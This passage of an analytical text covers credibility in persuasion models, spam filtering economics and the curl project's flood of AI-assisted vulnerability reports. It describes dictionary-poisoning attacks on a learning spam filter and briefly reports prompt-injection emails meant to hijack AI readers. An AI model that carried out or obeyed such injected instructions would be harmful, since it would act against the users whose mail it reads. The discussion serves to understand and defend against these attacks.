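| 25% | 1.50 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 30% | 1.40 | 0.300 | 0.350 |
| 33.3% | 1.33 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 35% | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.331 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.300 |

The last column has no sudden drop at one third. Like the raters who passed everything without looking, a leader who always dictates good news can't make fully revealing reports uninformative without dictating all of them. At ε = 0.35, such reports would still detect 65% of bad economies and never label a good one bad. The channel becomes uninformative because the leader no longer gains by asking for an honest report. The collapse would not happen if the firm, rather than the leader, could decide what the bank investigates.

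Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such collapses are common in their model. Unless the receiver would choose the sender's favourite action even when fully informed, there is some prior and level of credibility at which a small loss of credibility causes a sudden drop in what the sender can achieve. But the drop rarely happens right next to full credibility. The leader in the example loses nothing until the dictated share passes a quarter, because a more informative report can make up for the interference.

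The overall share of dictated reports can also be misleading. When the economy is good, the leader has no reason to alter a fully revealing report, so only interference in bad times matters. If the leader dictates 40% of reports in bad times and none in good times, only a fifth of all reports are dictated, but good news raises the probability of a good economy to just 71%, and the leader again does best by revealing nothing. Lipnowski and colleagues also mention the opposite pattern, where an autocrat is more likely to influence the media when the economy is rich, but that kind of interference would be harmless in this example.

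### When mistrust helps the receiver

The firm earns more when the leader dictates a third of reports (χ = 2/3) than when the bank is completely independent (χ = 1). At χ = 1, the leader keeps bad news vague. After bad news the firm expects to break even on a small investment, so the report doesn't raise its average profit above the 1/4 it would have earned without one. At χ = 2/3, the leader has to let the bank release conclusive bad news so that the firm will believe good news. The firm then doesn't invest after bad news. It earns an average of 1/2 when the news is good, which happens two thirds of the time, so its overall average profit is 1/3.

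In the leader's preferred equilibrium, the firm gains only when the dictated share is between a quarter and a third. Lipnowski and colleagues show that, for some priors and credibility levels, such gains arise when a fully credible sender would leave bad news vague. The judge can't gain this way because the prosecutor's best investigation already clears people conclusively. If the prosecutor could dictate three sevenths of the results, the judge would still be right only 70% of the time.

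A sender who controls prices can keep the receiver from benefiting from accurate information. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, study experts such as doctors and mechanics, who diagnose a problem and also sell the cure. In their model, the expert sets the prices and designs the diagnostic test. Above a critical level of credibility, the expert chooses a fully revealing test but charges so much that the client gains nothing from it. Stricter monitoring then raises the expert's profits without making the client better off.

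### A test in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested the theory on 384 students at New York University. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first announced a rule giving the probability of each message ("red", "blue" or blank) for each colour of ball, then saw the ball and could secretly change the rule. The message came from the announced rule with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group, and otherwise from the changed rule. Both players knew this probability. Each student played 25 paid rounds with changing partners, and the analysis used the last ten.

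In half of the groups, senders could lie. In the others, they could send a blank message but could not name the wrong colour. Fréchette and colleagues measured information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect user of Bayes' rule would have made:

| Chance that the announced rule applies | Senders can lie: predicted | Observed | Senders can only withhold: predicted | Observed |
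|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made messages more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they could only withhold information, because without commitment a receiver can treat silence as bad news. With full commitment, a ban on lying was predicted to make no difference, but the correlation was 0.77 with the ban and 0.34 without it.

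Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who behaved as if they had no power to commit. When senders could lie and their announced rule applied 80% of the time, about 30% of strategies amounted to sending "red" whatever the ball's colour, both in the announced rule and after seeing the ball. Another 46% were close to the theoretical optimum. An overseer who assumes every sender is a skilled strategist may therefore overestimate how much some of them will reveal.

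The experiment supports the theory on either side of the threshold but doesn't show where the threshold lies. With these payoffs, the announced rule must apply at least half the time for "red" to be convincing, and the experiment tested nothing between 20% and 80%. It also didn't test whether senders stop giving information below the threshold, because at 20% a sender facing a perfectly rational receiver would earn nothing under any rule, including an honest one. Many senders did announce informative rules, so a rational receiver's estimate of the probability of red would have averaged 41% when the ball was red and 30% when it was blue. The messages were slightly informative, but almost never enough to justify guessing red.

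The receivers applied Bayes' rule far from perfectly. In an extra treatment with only two messages, Fréchette and colleagues found that when the evidence favoured red, receivers guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" but only 38% if it was "blue". Most behaved as though they had a personal standard of proof, which was too strict for some and too lax for others. Stronger evidence still persuaded them more often, which was enough to make partly informative rules the most profitable for senders.

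Another treatment paid receivers only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, so they needed to be 75% sure of red, instead of 50%, to guess it. Senders, who had full commitment, responded by revealing more. The gap between the average probability of red when the ball was red and when it was blue rose from 0.30 to 0.42, although the theory predicted a larger rise, from 0.25 to 0.63. So a receiver may get better information by being harder to persuade. But the stricter standard also lowers the share of dictated messages that the channel can tolerate, here from one half to one sixth.

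### Watching the mix of messages

A receiver who can't check how the sender produces each message may still be able to check how often each message appears. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies when this is enough to make a sender keep to the policy it promised. In one example, 30% of a dealer's used cars are good, and buyers will buy any car that is at least 50% likely to be good. The dealer would like to promise to pass all the good cars and three sevenths of the bad ones, for a pass rate of 60%. But the dealer gets 2 for any car sold, and an unsold car is worth 1 to the dealer if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The dealer could therefore keep the same pass rate but fail all the good cars and pass only bad ones, earning an average of 1.5 per car instead of 1.2, so buyers who expect this buy nothing.

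The numbers are the same for a school that grades its students, except that the school gains more from placing an able student than a weak one. Swapping their grades would hurt the school, so employers can trust its grading policy if they can see the overall distribution of grades. Lin and Liu prove that every policy is credible in this sense when the sender cares only about the receiver's action, as the leader in the central-bank example does. If the firm could observe a long run of reports and knew how often good news should appear, it would notice if the leader dictated extra good news, and the leader would gain nothing by moving good news from good times to bad times.

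The receiver can also limit its own actions. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) recommends quotas for a receiver who doesn't know exactly what the sender wants or which tests are possible. A quota fixes in advance how often the receiver will take each action. For example, a judge might commit to convicting the 30% of defendants with the strongest evidence against them. The prosecutor then couldn't get more convictions by making the evidence vague. But the judge will sometimes have to give a verdict that the evidence in the case doesn't support.

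### Studies that nobody sees

A sender can mislead without falsifying anything. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) consider a sender who publicly commits to one study, then privately runs more and discloses only the results that help. They give the example of drug companies, which must register some trials in advance but can run others after approval. They cite a finding that only about 41% of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year reporting deadline.

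Suppose the leader's central bank is fully credible, but the leader can also run a private study. After the bank's vague bad news, the economy still has a 1/4 chance of being good. The leader could run a fully revealing study and publish it only if the economy turned out to be good, which would raise the firm's investment from 1 to 2. A firm that suspects this will treat the absence of a second study as further bad news and may not invest at all. The prosecutor has no use for a second study, since the first one either persuades the judge or proves innocence. Vague bad news can therefore lead the receiver to suspect the sender of hiding studies, just as it can let the receiver gain from mistrust.

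Dai and colleagues show that the problem arises only if the receiver doesn't know how many extra studies the sender can run. If the receiver knows that the limit is three, the sender can prove that nothing is hidden by running three uninformative studies and publishing them all. If the receiver is uncertain enough about the limit, and the sender could still gain from selective disclosure after running its best public study, then no equilibrium gives the sender as much as full commitment would.

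### Wrong beliefs, several senders and repeated dealings

The threshold of one third assumes that the firm knows χ. Suppose the firm believes that χ is 2/3 and makes the large investment after good news from a fully revealing report, but the leader dictates half of the reports. The firm then earns 1/4 on average, no more than it would with no report. If the leader dictates 60%, the firm earns only 0.2 and would be better off ignoring the bank. Uncertainty about χ is less of a problem. For a single report, only the average value of χ matters, so a firm that thinks 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely can act as if χ were 0.7.

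A second institution can raise the threshold. If two banks each produce a fully revealing report, and the leader's success in pressuring one is independent of success with the other, both report good news in a bad economy with probability ε². The firm can then make the large investment after two good reports as long as ε is at most 58%. If the leader can always pressure both banks at once, the second report adds no information and the threshold stays at one third.

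The receiver may also not know what kind of sender it faces. Srivastava and colleagues add senders who know nothing about the truth and want only to push the receiver's estimate up or down. These ignorant senders can improve communication by changing how informed senders behave. Suppose informed senders have a bias of 0.2. If everyone is informed, they say "low" only when the truth is below 0.1, and the receiver's mean squared error is 0.061. If a tenth of senders are ignorant and always say "low", the word becomes weaker evidence of a low value. Informed senders then use it for anything below about 0.23, which splits the range more evenly, and the error falls to 0.054. If the ignorant senders always say "high" instead, the error rises to 0.064. The effect of a given share of ignorant senders can therefore depend on the direction in which they push.

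In repeated dealings, a reputation for honesty can partly replace commitment. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) studies a patient sender who faces a series of receivers, none of whom knows how much the sender dislikes lying. The sender may forgo a profitable lie so that later receivers will believe it. This works best when later receivers can find out whether earlier messages were true, as they eventually can with claims about the economy but may never be able to with claims about a defendant's guilt.

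## Why does email still work when so much of it is spam?

Kaspersky (2026), a security company, counts 44.99% of the world's email in 2025 as spam, including scams, phishing and malware as well as unwanted advertising. That share was 2.28 percentage points lower than in 2024, but it rose above 51% in November and December, according to *Spam and phishing reports* on Securelist, Kaspersky's research site. Around 2010, security companies commonly put spam's share between 80% and 90%.

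These figures are rough. Kaspersky's figures and the yearly series in Statista's *Spam share of global email traffic 2011-2023* (2024) both come from mail handled by Kaspersky's own products, and another observer may see quite different spam. Kaspersky traced 32.5% of spam in 2025 to Russia and 10.6% to the United States. In a test of spam filters, *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) traced 3.4% of their spam to Russia and 67.5% to the United States. TechRadar's *Email is at an inflection point* reports the web host Hostinger's finding that fewer than half of the emails now sent get past spam filters to an inbox. Hostinger also found that people write only 13% of email and that the other 87% comes from automated systems, which presumably send receipts and newsletters as well as spam.

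In the early 2000s, much more of the spam reached people's inboxes. When Pew Research Center (2003) surveyed email users, about a third said at least 60% of their inbox was spam, and 15% said they spent half an hour or more a day dealing with it. Few inboxes have that much spam now, mainly because filters have improved.

### What reaches the inbox

Suppose that 90% of mail is spam and that a filter loses 0.1% of good mail. Out of 1,000 messages, 900 are spam and 100 are good, and on average 99.9 of the good ones arrive. If the filter catches 99.9% of spam, 0.9 spam messages get through, and spam makes up under 1% of the inbox. If it catches only 90%, 90 get through, and spam makes up 47%. The table gives the share of spam in the inbox for other combinations:

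| Spam as a share of all mail | Filter catches 90% | Filter catches 99% | Filter catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 7.6% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 47% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 91% | 50% | 9.0% |

A tenfold rise in the ratio of spam to good mail does as much harm as a tenfold rise in the fraction of spam that the filter misses, but the fraction missed varies far more. Cutting spam from 90% of mail to 45% lowers the ratio 11-fold, whereas switching from a filter that catches 90% of spam to one of the best lowers the fraction missed more than a thousandfold. In Răileanu and Luca's test, a Bitdefender product caught 99.994% of spam and blocked no good mail. With that filter, even if 90% of mail were spam, only about one in every 1,850 messages reaching the inbox would be spam.

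That result probably makes filters in general look better than they are. Half of the products were tested privately, so their results are unpublished. Some of the test's spam comes from networks of decoy addresses, which attract bulk mail rather than messages written for one victim. The Bitdefender product also missed phishing messages at about five times its rate for spam in general, though that was still only 0.03% of phishing messages.

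Good mail that a filter blocks is hard to recover. If 90% of mail is spam and a filter catches 99.9% of it, only about one message in 9,000 in the spam folder is good, so hardly anyone would find it worth looking there. Suppose losing a good message is as bad as receiving 100 spam messages. Even the filter that catches 90% of spam is then worth using whenever spam makes up between 10% and 99.9% of mail, by the formula for when a verdict can change a decision. Above 99.9%, so much of the mail that passed would be spam that the user would do better to give up email. For the filter that catches 99.9% of spam, the upper limit is 99.999%.

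### How a filter scores a message

Early filters used rules that people wrote by hand. According to 150sec, one filter checked each message against hundreds of rules and added points for every match, but spammers got round such rules within days by misspelling words and changing addresses. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham proposed in his essay *A Plan for Spam* that filters learn from each user's own mail which words suggest spam.

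Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, describe how a popular filter of this kind, SpamBayes, worked:

1. It splits the message into tokens, which are mostly words.
2. It gives each token a raw score, equal to the fraction of past spam that contains the token divided by the sum of that fraction and the corresponding fraction of good mail. A word that appears in 20% of spam and 0.2% of good mail scores 0.99.
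3. It pulls the scores of rare tokens towards a neutral value. If n past messages contain the token, the adjusted score is (s·x + n·raw score)/(s + n), where x is the neutral value and s sets how strongly it counts. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word that has appeared only once, in a spam message, scores 0.75 instead of 1.
4. It ignores tokens that score between 0.4 and 0.6, takes up to 150 of the most extreme ones, and combines them into a single score from 0 to 1. The method it uses, which the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for combining independent significance tests, treats each token as separate evidence.
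5. By default it labels the message good if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

A message with two words typical of spam, scoring 0.99 and 0.9, gets a combined score of 0.99, so the filter labels it spam. If the spammer adds one word typical of good mail, with a score of 0.2, the combined score falls to 0.86 and the label changes to "unsure". Word choice is therefore an easy signal for spammers to fake.

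### Signals from the sender

Filters now also use evidence about who sent a message, including authentication methods such as DKIM, a cryptographic signature that ties a message to an internet domain. DKIM makes it hard for a spammer to sign as a bank, but the spammer can register a different domain and sign with that. Răileanu and Luca describe a fake demand for an unpaid invoice and a fake notice from a Romanian bank, both with valid signatures from domains unrelated to the supposed sender. Domains are also cheap. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2025* (2025) counted nearly 20 million domains used in attacks and found that bulk registration for criminal purposes had risen 177%.

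Filters also look at reputation, meaning what a domain or machine has sent before, because a newly registered domain has no history. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) tracked a blacklist of 4 to 6 million internet addresses that had sent mail to decoy accounts. Most mail domains accepted less mail from a machine once it was on the list. Such blacklists had already led spammers to build botnets, networks of hijacked computers whose addresses were not yet blacklisted.

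Spammers often find it easier to use someone else's good reputation than to build their own. Securelist describes spammers who put a scam in the description of a Google Form, then fill in the form themselves and enter the victim's address as their own. Google's servers then send the victim a genuine notification containing the scam. Others created an organisation on OpenAI's platform, put the scam in its name, and invited victims to join. Spammers also use compromised accounts, which sent 33% of commercial spam in early 2026, according to a report by the security company VIPRE cited by TechRadar.

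Volume is harder to fake, because a bulk spammer's income depends on it. The Storm botnet, which Kanich and colleagues infiltrated, spread its mailings over tens of thousands of machines and varied the text of every message. Even so, more than three quarters of the machines that stayed off the blacklist had never managed to deliver any spam, so they were of no use to the spammer.

### Filtering as a game

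Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalls developers' hope that filters that learn would keep up with spam by themselves, and complains that machine learning had turned into "a cat and mouse game". Spammers could use machine learning too. *Adversarial machine learning* recounts that in 2004 John Graham-Cumming used one learning filter to find which words to add to a spam message to get it past another.

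In the same year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed this contest as a game in *Adversarial Classification*, looking for the filter's best strategy against a spammer who also plays as well as possible. Suppose a message would earn the spammer 10 cents if it reached the inbox, but scores five points too high to pass. Each innocent word the spammer adds lowers the score by one point and the earnings by one cent, because the advertisement becomes harder to read. The spammer adds five words and earns 5 cents. If the filter's designer expects this and makes the cutoff five points stricter, the spammer needs ten words and earns nothing.

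So a filter needn't recognise every disguise, as long as a disguise good enough to get through costs more than the message would earn. But the stricter cutoff also blocks any good mail that scores within those five points. The best cutoff depends on what the disguise costs, how much good mail falls in that range, and how much losing that mail matters.

Spammers don't usually know a filter's scores. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a filter to find profitable messages that it doesn't block. This is easy to try with a free email service, since anyone can open an account, send messages to it and see which ones go to the spam folder. Kanich and colleagues used test accounts this way to measure how much spam got through. Graham's idea of training a filter on each user's own mail makes such tests less useful, because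 the filter on the spammer's test account differs from the victims' filters.

### Poisoning the filter

In these games the attacker changes only the spam. Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker could also change the filter by sending messages that the filter would later train on. They assumed that the user would correctly label every such message as spam.

The simplest attack tested on the SpamBayes filter was to send messages that contained a whole dictionary, so that the filter would learn to associate ordinary words with spam. Researchers trained it on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, each containing the 90,000 words most common in a collection of online discussions. With about 1% of the training mail under the attacker's control, the filter misclassified 36% of good messages.

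So few messages were enough because of how the filter scores words. A word that appears in 10 of the 5,000 good messages and 2 of the 5,000 spam messages has a raw score of 0.17. After the attack, 103 spam messages contain the word, and its score rises to 0.91. A word that appears in 4,000 messages of each kind stays at 0.50. The attack therefore works on less common words, such as names and technical terms, which are often the best evidence that a message is good.

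The attacker's share is much larger when measured in other ways. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack messages were 2% of the mail, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the other messages, or about 86% of the total. The attacker also wrote 101 of the 113 messages that contain the word in the example. The filter judges each word only from the messages that contain it, so the attacker supplied most of the evidence about that word.

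The poisoned filter still caught almost as much spam as before, so J stayed well above zero. But a user who counts misclassified messages as lost and minds losing a good message 100 times as much as receiving spam should use such a filter only if more than 97% of mail is spam. Nelson and colleagues expected users to switch the filter off, which would let all the spam in.

An attacker can also target a single message. In another experiment, Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who tries to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid by sending the customer spam full of words the bid is likely to contain. With 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targeted messages.

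They tested two defences. One trained a small filter with and without each new message, compared the two versions on 50 other messages, and rejected the new message if it caused too many mistakes. Each dictionary message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more good messages on average, while ordinary spam messages caused at most 4.4 more mistakes, so a cutoff between those figures separated them perfectly. This defence couldn't detect attacks aimed at a single message, because that message hadn't arrived yet. The other defence adjusted the cutoffs for "good" and "spam" after training. It kept good mail out of the spam folder, but labelled almost all spam "unsure".

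The first defence is close to what a careful user might do anyway. When it came up on the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand. Nelson and colleagues also note that some filters used word scores as only one part of a broader strategy, which would limit the damage from poisoning them. (A later section looks at poisoned training data for language models.)

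### What spam earns

Kanich and colleagues measured how much money spam makes by altering the instructions that Storm sent to some of its machines. Links in the spam then led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. Over 26 days in 2008, the altered machines tried to send about 348 million advertisements for an online pharmacy:

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
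| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The copied site stopped people at the checkout, but if every attempted purchase had gone through, the campaign would have made one sale for every 12 million messages. The average order was close to $100, so the whole campaign would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages. For comparison, Kanich and colleagues cite an average response rate of 2.15% for advertisements by post, which cost at least $250 per thousand to send.

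The altered machines were only about 1.5% of the botnet. Kanich and colleagues estimate that the full campaign earned around $9,500 per active day, or roughly $3.5 million over a year of continuous sending. A pharmacy of this sort typically paid the spammer about half, so the spammer earned about $4 per million messages. Botnet owners reportedly charged just under $80 to send a million, and at that price the campaign would have lost a lot of money. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners were advertising for themselves, and so paid only for building and running the botnet. They warn against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns.

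With margins this thin, a better filter can change how much spam people send. Suppose a spammer earns $4 per million messages and sending them costs $1, for a profit of $3. If better filters let through half as many of those messages, the profit falls to $1, and the spammer must send three times as many to make the same money. If filters halve the number again, the profit is zero and the spammer stops. Better filters can therefore increase spam's share of traffic at first and reduce it later. Kanich and colleagues say that filters had made spammers send more. The lower share since then may mean that some campaigns are no longer profitable, though growth in legitimate automated mail would also reduce it.

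Spam could remain profitable even though it hardly ever reached users of the best filters, because many other people seem to have had weaker ones. Only about one pharmacy advertisement in 15,000 reached the inboxes of the test accounts at Gmail. If every mail provider had filtered that well, about 24,000 of the 348 million advertisements would have arrived, and 44% of the people who received one would have had to click on it to produce the visits that Kanich and colleagues recorded. Unless many people were clicking on links in their spam folders, most visitors must have had much weaker filters. Kanich and colleagues also found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective defence.

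Large providers can filter spam at a lower cost per user, which *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012) gives as one reason why a few companies now handle so much of the world's email. Reiley and Rao estimate that society loses $100 for every dollar of profit a spammer makes, three times the ratio for car theft. Unlike the dishonest raters who tried to silence a panel, spammers as a group don't want to make email useless, because they would lose their income if people stopped reading it. But each spammer bears almost none of the harm from one more campaign, and so has little reason to hold back.

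### Fewer words and better writing

Much of today's phishing is hard for a filter to detect from its wording alone. Răileanu and Luca describe a fake invoice that was a short, plain notice with a link. The linked page collected details of the visitor's browser and time zone before redirecting them, so an automatic scanner could easily miss the final destination. Securelist reports that scammers have also put web addresses in QR codes and moved the codes from the message into PDF attachments. Filters therefore have to check where a message's links and codes lead as well as its wording.

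AI can now write a fluent, personal and different message to every recipient at almost no cost. Storm was already using templates to make every message different in 2008, but clumsy wording is no longer much of a clue, and personal messages may also earn more. Suppose each earns 100 times as much as one of Storm's advertisements. A spammer could then make the same money by sending a hundredth as many, which would make blacklists and volume checks less effective. The spammer could also send as many as before and make the same money if filters let through only a hundredth as many. Sender reputation still helps filters, because AI-written text doesn't improve it.

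Some malicious email is now meant for software instead of people. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks*, reports that Microsoft's filter caught almost 10,000 messages in four weeks that contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an AI system that reads them. Microsoft now quarantines these messages as phishing. They are still rare compared with malicious attachments, of which Kaspersky's products blocked about 11 million in an average four weeks of 2025. But a person may see nothing wrong with such a message, so users' spam reports, which filters often train on, may do little to help catch them.

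## When do false reports make a review queue not worth reading?

Software can check billions of emails because checking each one takes almost no computing. When people must read the reports, as with security flaws in a program, every false report takes up someone's time. Even if the readers judge every report correctly, so that J is 1, they may lose more by reading the queue than by ignoring it.

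### The price of reading

Suppose that a report costs c to read and that a valid one brings a benefit b. If a share v of reports is valid, reading one brings v·b on average, so reading pays only if

v > c/b.

A team that spends five hours on each report, and thinks a valid one is worth 50 hours of work, should read the queue only while more than 10% of reports are valid. If a valid report is worth 5,000 hours, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The share of valid reports, v, corresponds to the honest share, 1 − ε, though many invalid reports come from people who are sincerely mistaken.

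The benefit b is what the team gains compared with not reading, so a flaw that somebody else would report next week adds little to it. False reports also take longer to dismiss when they are more convincing. Suppose that a valid report takes five hours to review and is worth 50 hours, for a net gain of 45. If a false report takes one hour to dismiss, the queue is worth reading when more than 2.2% of reports are valid. If false reports become so convincing that each takes ten hours, the threshold rises to 18%, even if their number doesn't increase.

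A team's time is also limited. If it has 40 hours a week and each report takes five, it can read eight reports a week. Suppose a quarter of reports are valid, however many arrive. If six arrive each week, the team keeps up and finds 1.5 valid ones on average. If twelve arrive, it finds two on average, but the backlog grows by four reports a week. After a year, 208 reports are waiting, and a new one has to wait six months for its turn. The valid share hasn't changed, and each report would still be worth reading if there were time, but attackers may find the same flaws while the reports wait.

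When valid reports take longer to read than false ones, a queue can overflow because a larger share of its reports are valid. If a valid report takes eight hours and a false one takes four, a team with 40 hours a week can read eight reports when a quarter are valid, but fewer than six when three quarters are.

### How curl's reports got worse

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. In 2019 it began paying for reports of security vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many organisations. By the start of 2024 it had received 415 reports. The curl team confirmed 64 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities and found that another 77 described ordinary bugs. The other two thirds were neither, but most were easy to dismiss.

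In 2025, the share of reports to curl that were confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's security team, describes the effect on the team in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Each report occupied three or four of the seven members for half an hour to three hours each, and some members might have had only three hours a week for curl. Each report therefore took 1.5 to 12 person-hours. When 15% of reports were valid, the team spent 10 to 80 person-hours for each vulnerability it confirmed, and at 5% it spent 30 to 240.

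Fixing a flaw in software on billions of devices could easily be worth 240 hours to the public. But curl's users got most of that benefit while the team did nearly all of the work, so a queue can be well worth reading for society even if it exhausts the people who read it.

About 20% of the reports in early 2025 were "AI slop", meaning obviously AI-written reports of flaws that usually didn't exist. These can't fully explain the fall in the confirmed share, which would still have been only about 6% without them. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many other reporters in ways that were harder to spot. Good reports may also have become scarcer, perhaps because researchers had already found the easiest flaws. At about two reports a week, a 5% share is about three confirmed vulnerabilities in half a year, compared with an average of seven before 2024. The difference could be due to chance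 because the numbers are so small.

The reward made speculative reports attractive. Over its life, curl's programme paid reporters a little over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. A report with a 1% chance of being right was therefore worth more than $11 on average to its sender, who could produce it with AI in minutes. The same report could take the team a day's work.

One possible remedy was to charge reporters a fee and refund it if they were right. With a reward of $1,150 and a $50 fee, a report with less than about a 4% chance of being right would lose money on average. Stenberg thought a fee would be hostile in an open project and a burden to administer. It also wouldn't deter people who were sure they had found something, and many reporters seemed to believe they were helping. Instead, curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026.

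### Why they got better again

When it ended the reward, curl also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Far fewer arrived in February. GitHub's tools for handling private reports turned out to lack features that the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a reward. Reports then came faster than ever, and most were good:

| Period | Reward | Platform | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
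|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | Yes | HackerOne | Under two a week | 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Two a week at first, three or four by September | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Far fewer | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The change of platform is the least convincing explanation for the improvement, since HackerOne hosted both the worst reports and the best. The month on GitHub may have driven away some careless reporters, but it can't explain why so many good reports arrived afterwards.

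Ending the reward probably drove away people who reported on the chance of being paid. Stenberg's weekly email of 13 March 2026 said that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward since curl began stating in its contact file that there was none. But the number of reports doubled and the share confirmed roughly tripled, so there were about six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities, an increase that withdrawing a payment would not normally produce.

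Better AI tools could explain the improvement in the reports. Nearly all the reports now showed signs of AI, and the tools had become good at finding real flaws and writing code to demonstrate them. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same thing. These projects can't all have stopped paying for reports in the same month, so an end to payments doesn't explain the change across all of them.

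Curl's experience can't show whether the junk would have disappeared if the reward had stayed, because payment ended only weeks before the better reports arrived and no part of the queue kept the reward for comparison. Other projects give mixed evidence. Ruby and Rails, which also paid through HackerOne, had no comparable surge in 2025, so a reward doesn't always cause one. But Google's open-source programme, which paid for reports, was still getting many invalid ones in October 2026, when anyone could use the better tools. Most likely, better tools brought the good reports and ending the reward helped to keep the bad ones away.

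### Too many good reports

The improvement increased the team's workload. In slides from October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. By late spring, more than one arrived each day. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) then announced that the project would accept vulnerability reports in July only from customers with support contracts.

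The maintainers rested, and feared a rush of reports when they reopened on 3 August, but Stenberg's weekly emails of August 2026 record only seven in the first week, one of which the team confirmed, and a low rate the week after. Some of the reports expected in July may never have been written, since people who use AI to look for flaws in curl can look at something else when curl isn't accepting reports. But reports had hardly slowed in other security teams that Stenberg belonged to, which had stayed open.

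The lull ended in the autumn, when a report from Anthropic revealed a vulnerability that curl rated "high", its first since 2023. The team brought forward a release that fixed it, along with 23 other vulnerabilities. If the report had arrived in July, nobody at curl would have read it. A long run of trivial reports is therefore weak evidence that a queue is worthless, because one serious flaw can account for most of the value of several hundred reports.

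By late October about ten reports were arriving per day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejected advice that the team ignore anything written with AI, because the reports were typically accurate and ignoring them would leave users exposed. The team couldn't dismiss all minor vulnerabilities either, because reporters could appeal to the international system that catalogues vulnerabilities, and somebody else would then list the flaw (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

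From 26 October, curl instead asked people to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public. Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can share the work. However, attackers can also read the reports, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw. The curl team thought it unlikely that many serious flaws would become public by mistake, because over 90% of reports in recent years fell into the less serious group and reporters hardly ever underrate what they have found.

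The next test came from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to search important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. In early November it sent curl 45 at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs.
- 1 was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

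The valid share is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real bug counts. The team had also begun using a stricter standard for vulnerabilities, so the 11% isn't directly comparable with the 15–16% from the spring. The confirmed share can fall because reviewers become stricter as well as because reports get worse.

The benefit of each valid report had also fallen. Many findings depended on combinations of settings that nobody was likely to use, and no user had ever encountered the problems. Stenberg writes that if the findings stay this trivial, it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part. In the formula, a smaller benefit b raises the threshold, so a queue can stop being worth reading even if its valid share stays the same.

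In the third week of November the team received eight new reports and confirmed none of them. On 5 December, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that OSS-Scanner had produced another 25 findings, all of low severity. The team put them aside until after its next release, which already had 19 vulnerabilities awaiting publication.

### Other bug-report programmes

HackerOne's platform-wide figures show the same pressure. Rice, in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, reports 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, with the valid share steady at roughly 25%. Valid reports also rose by 76%, from about 6,700 to 11,700, while invalid ones rose from about 20,000 to 35,200, so the increase does not mostly reflect a loss of quality. The share of valid reports that were critical or high-severity also grew, from 26–28% to 32%.

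Over the same year, organisations on the platform increased the number of flaws they fixed by only 19%. If they had previously been fixing valid flaws as fast as they came in, they would now be fixing about two thirds of them. HackerOne sells tools for processing reports, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way, but its numbers are what one would expect if the queue overflowed while the share of false reports stayed constant.

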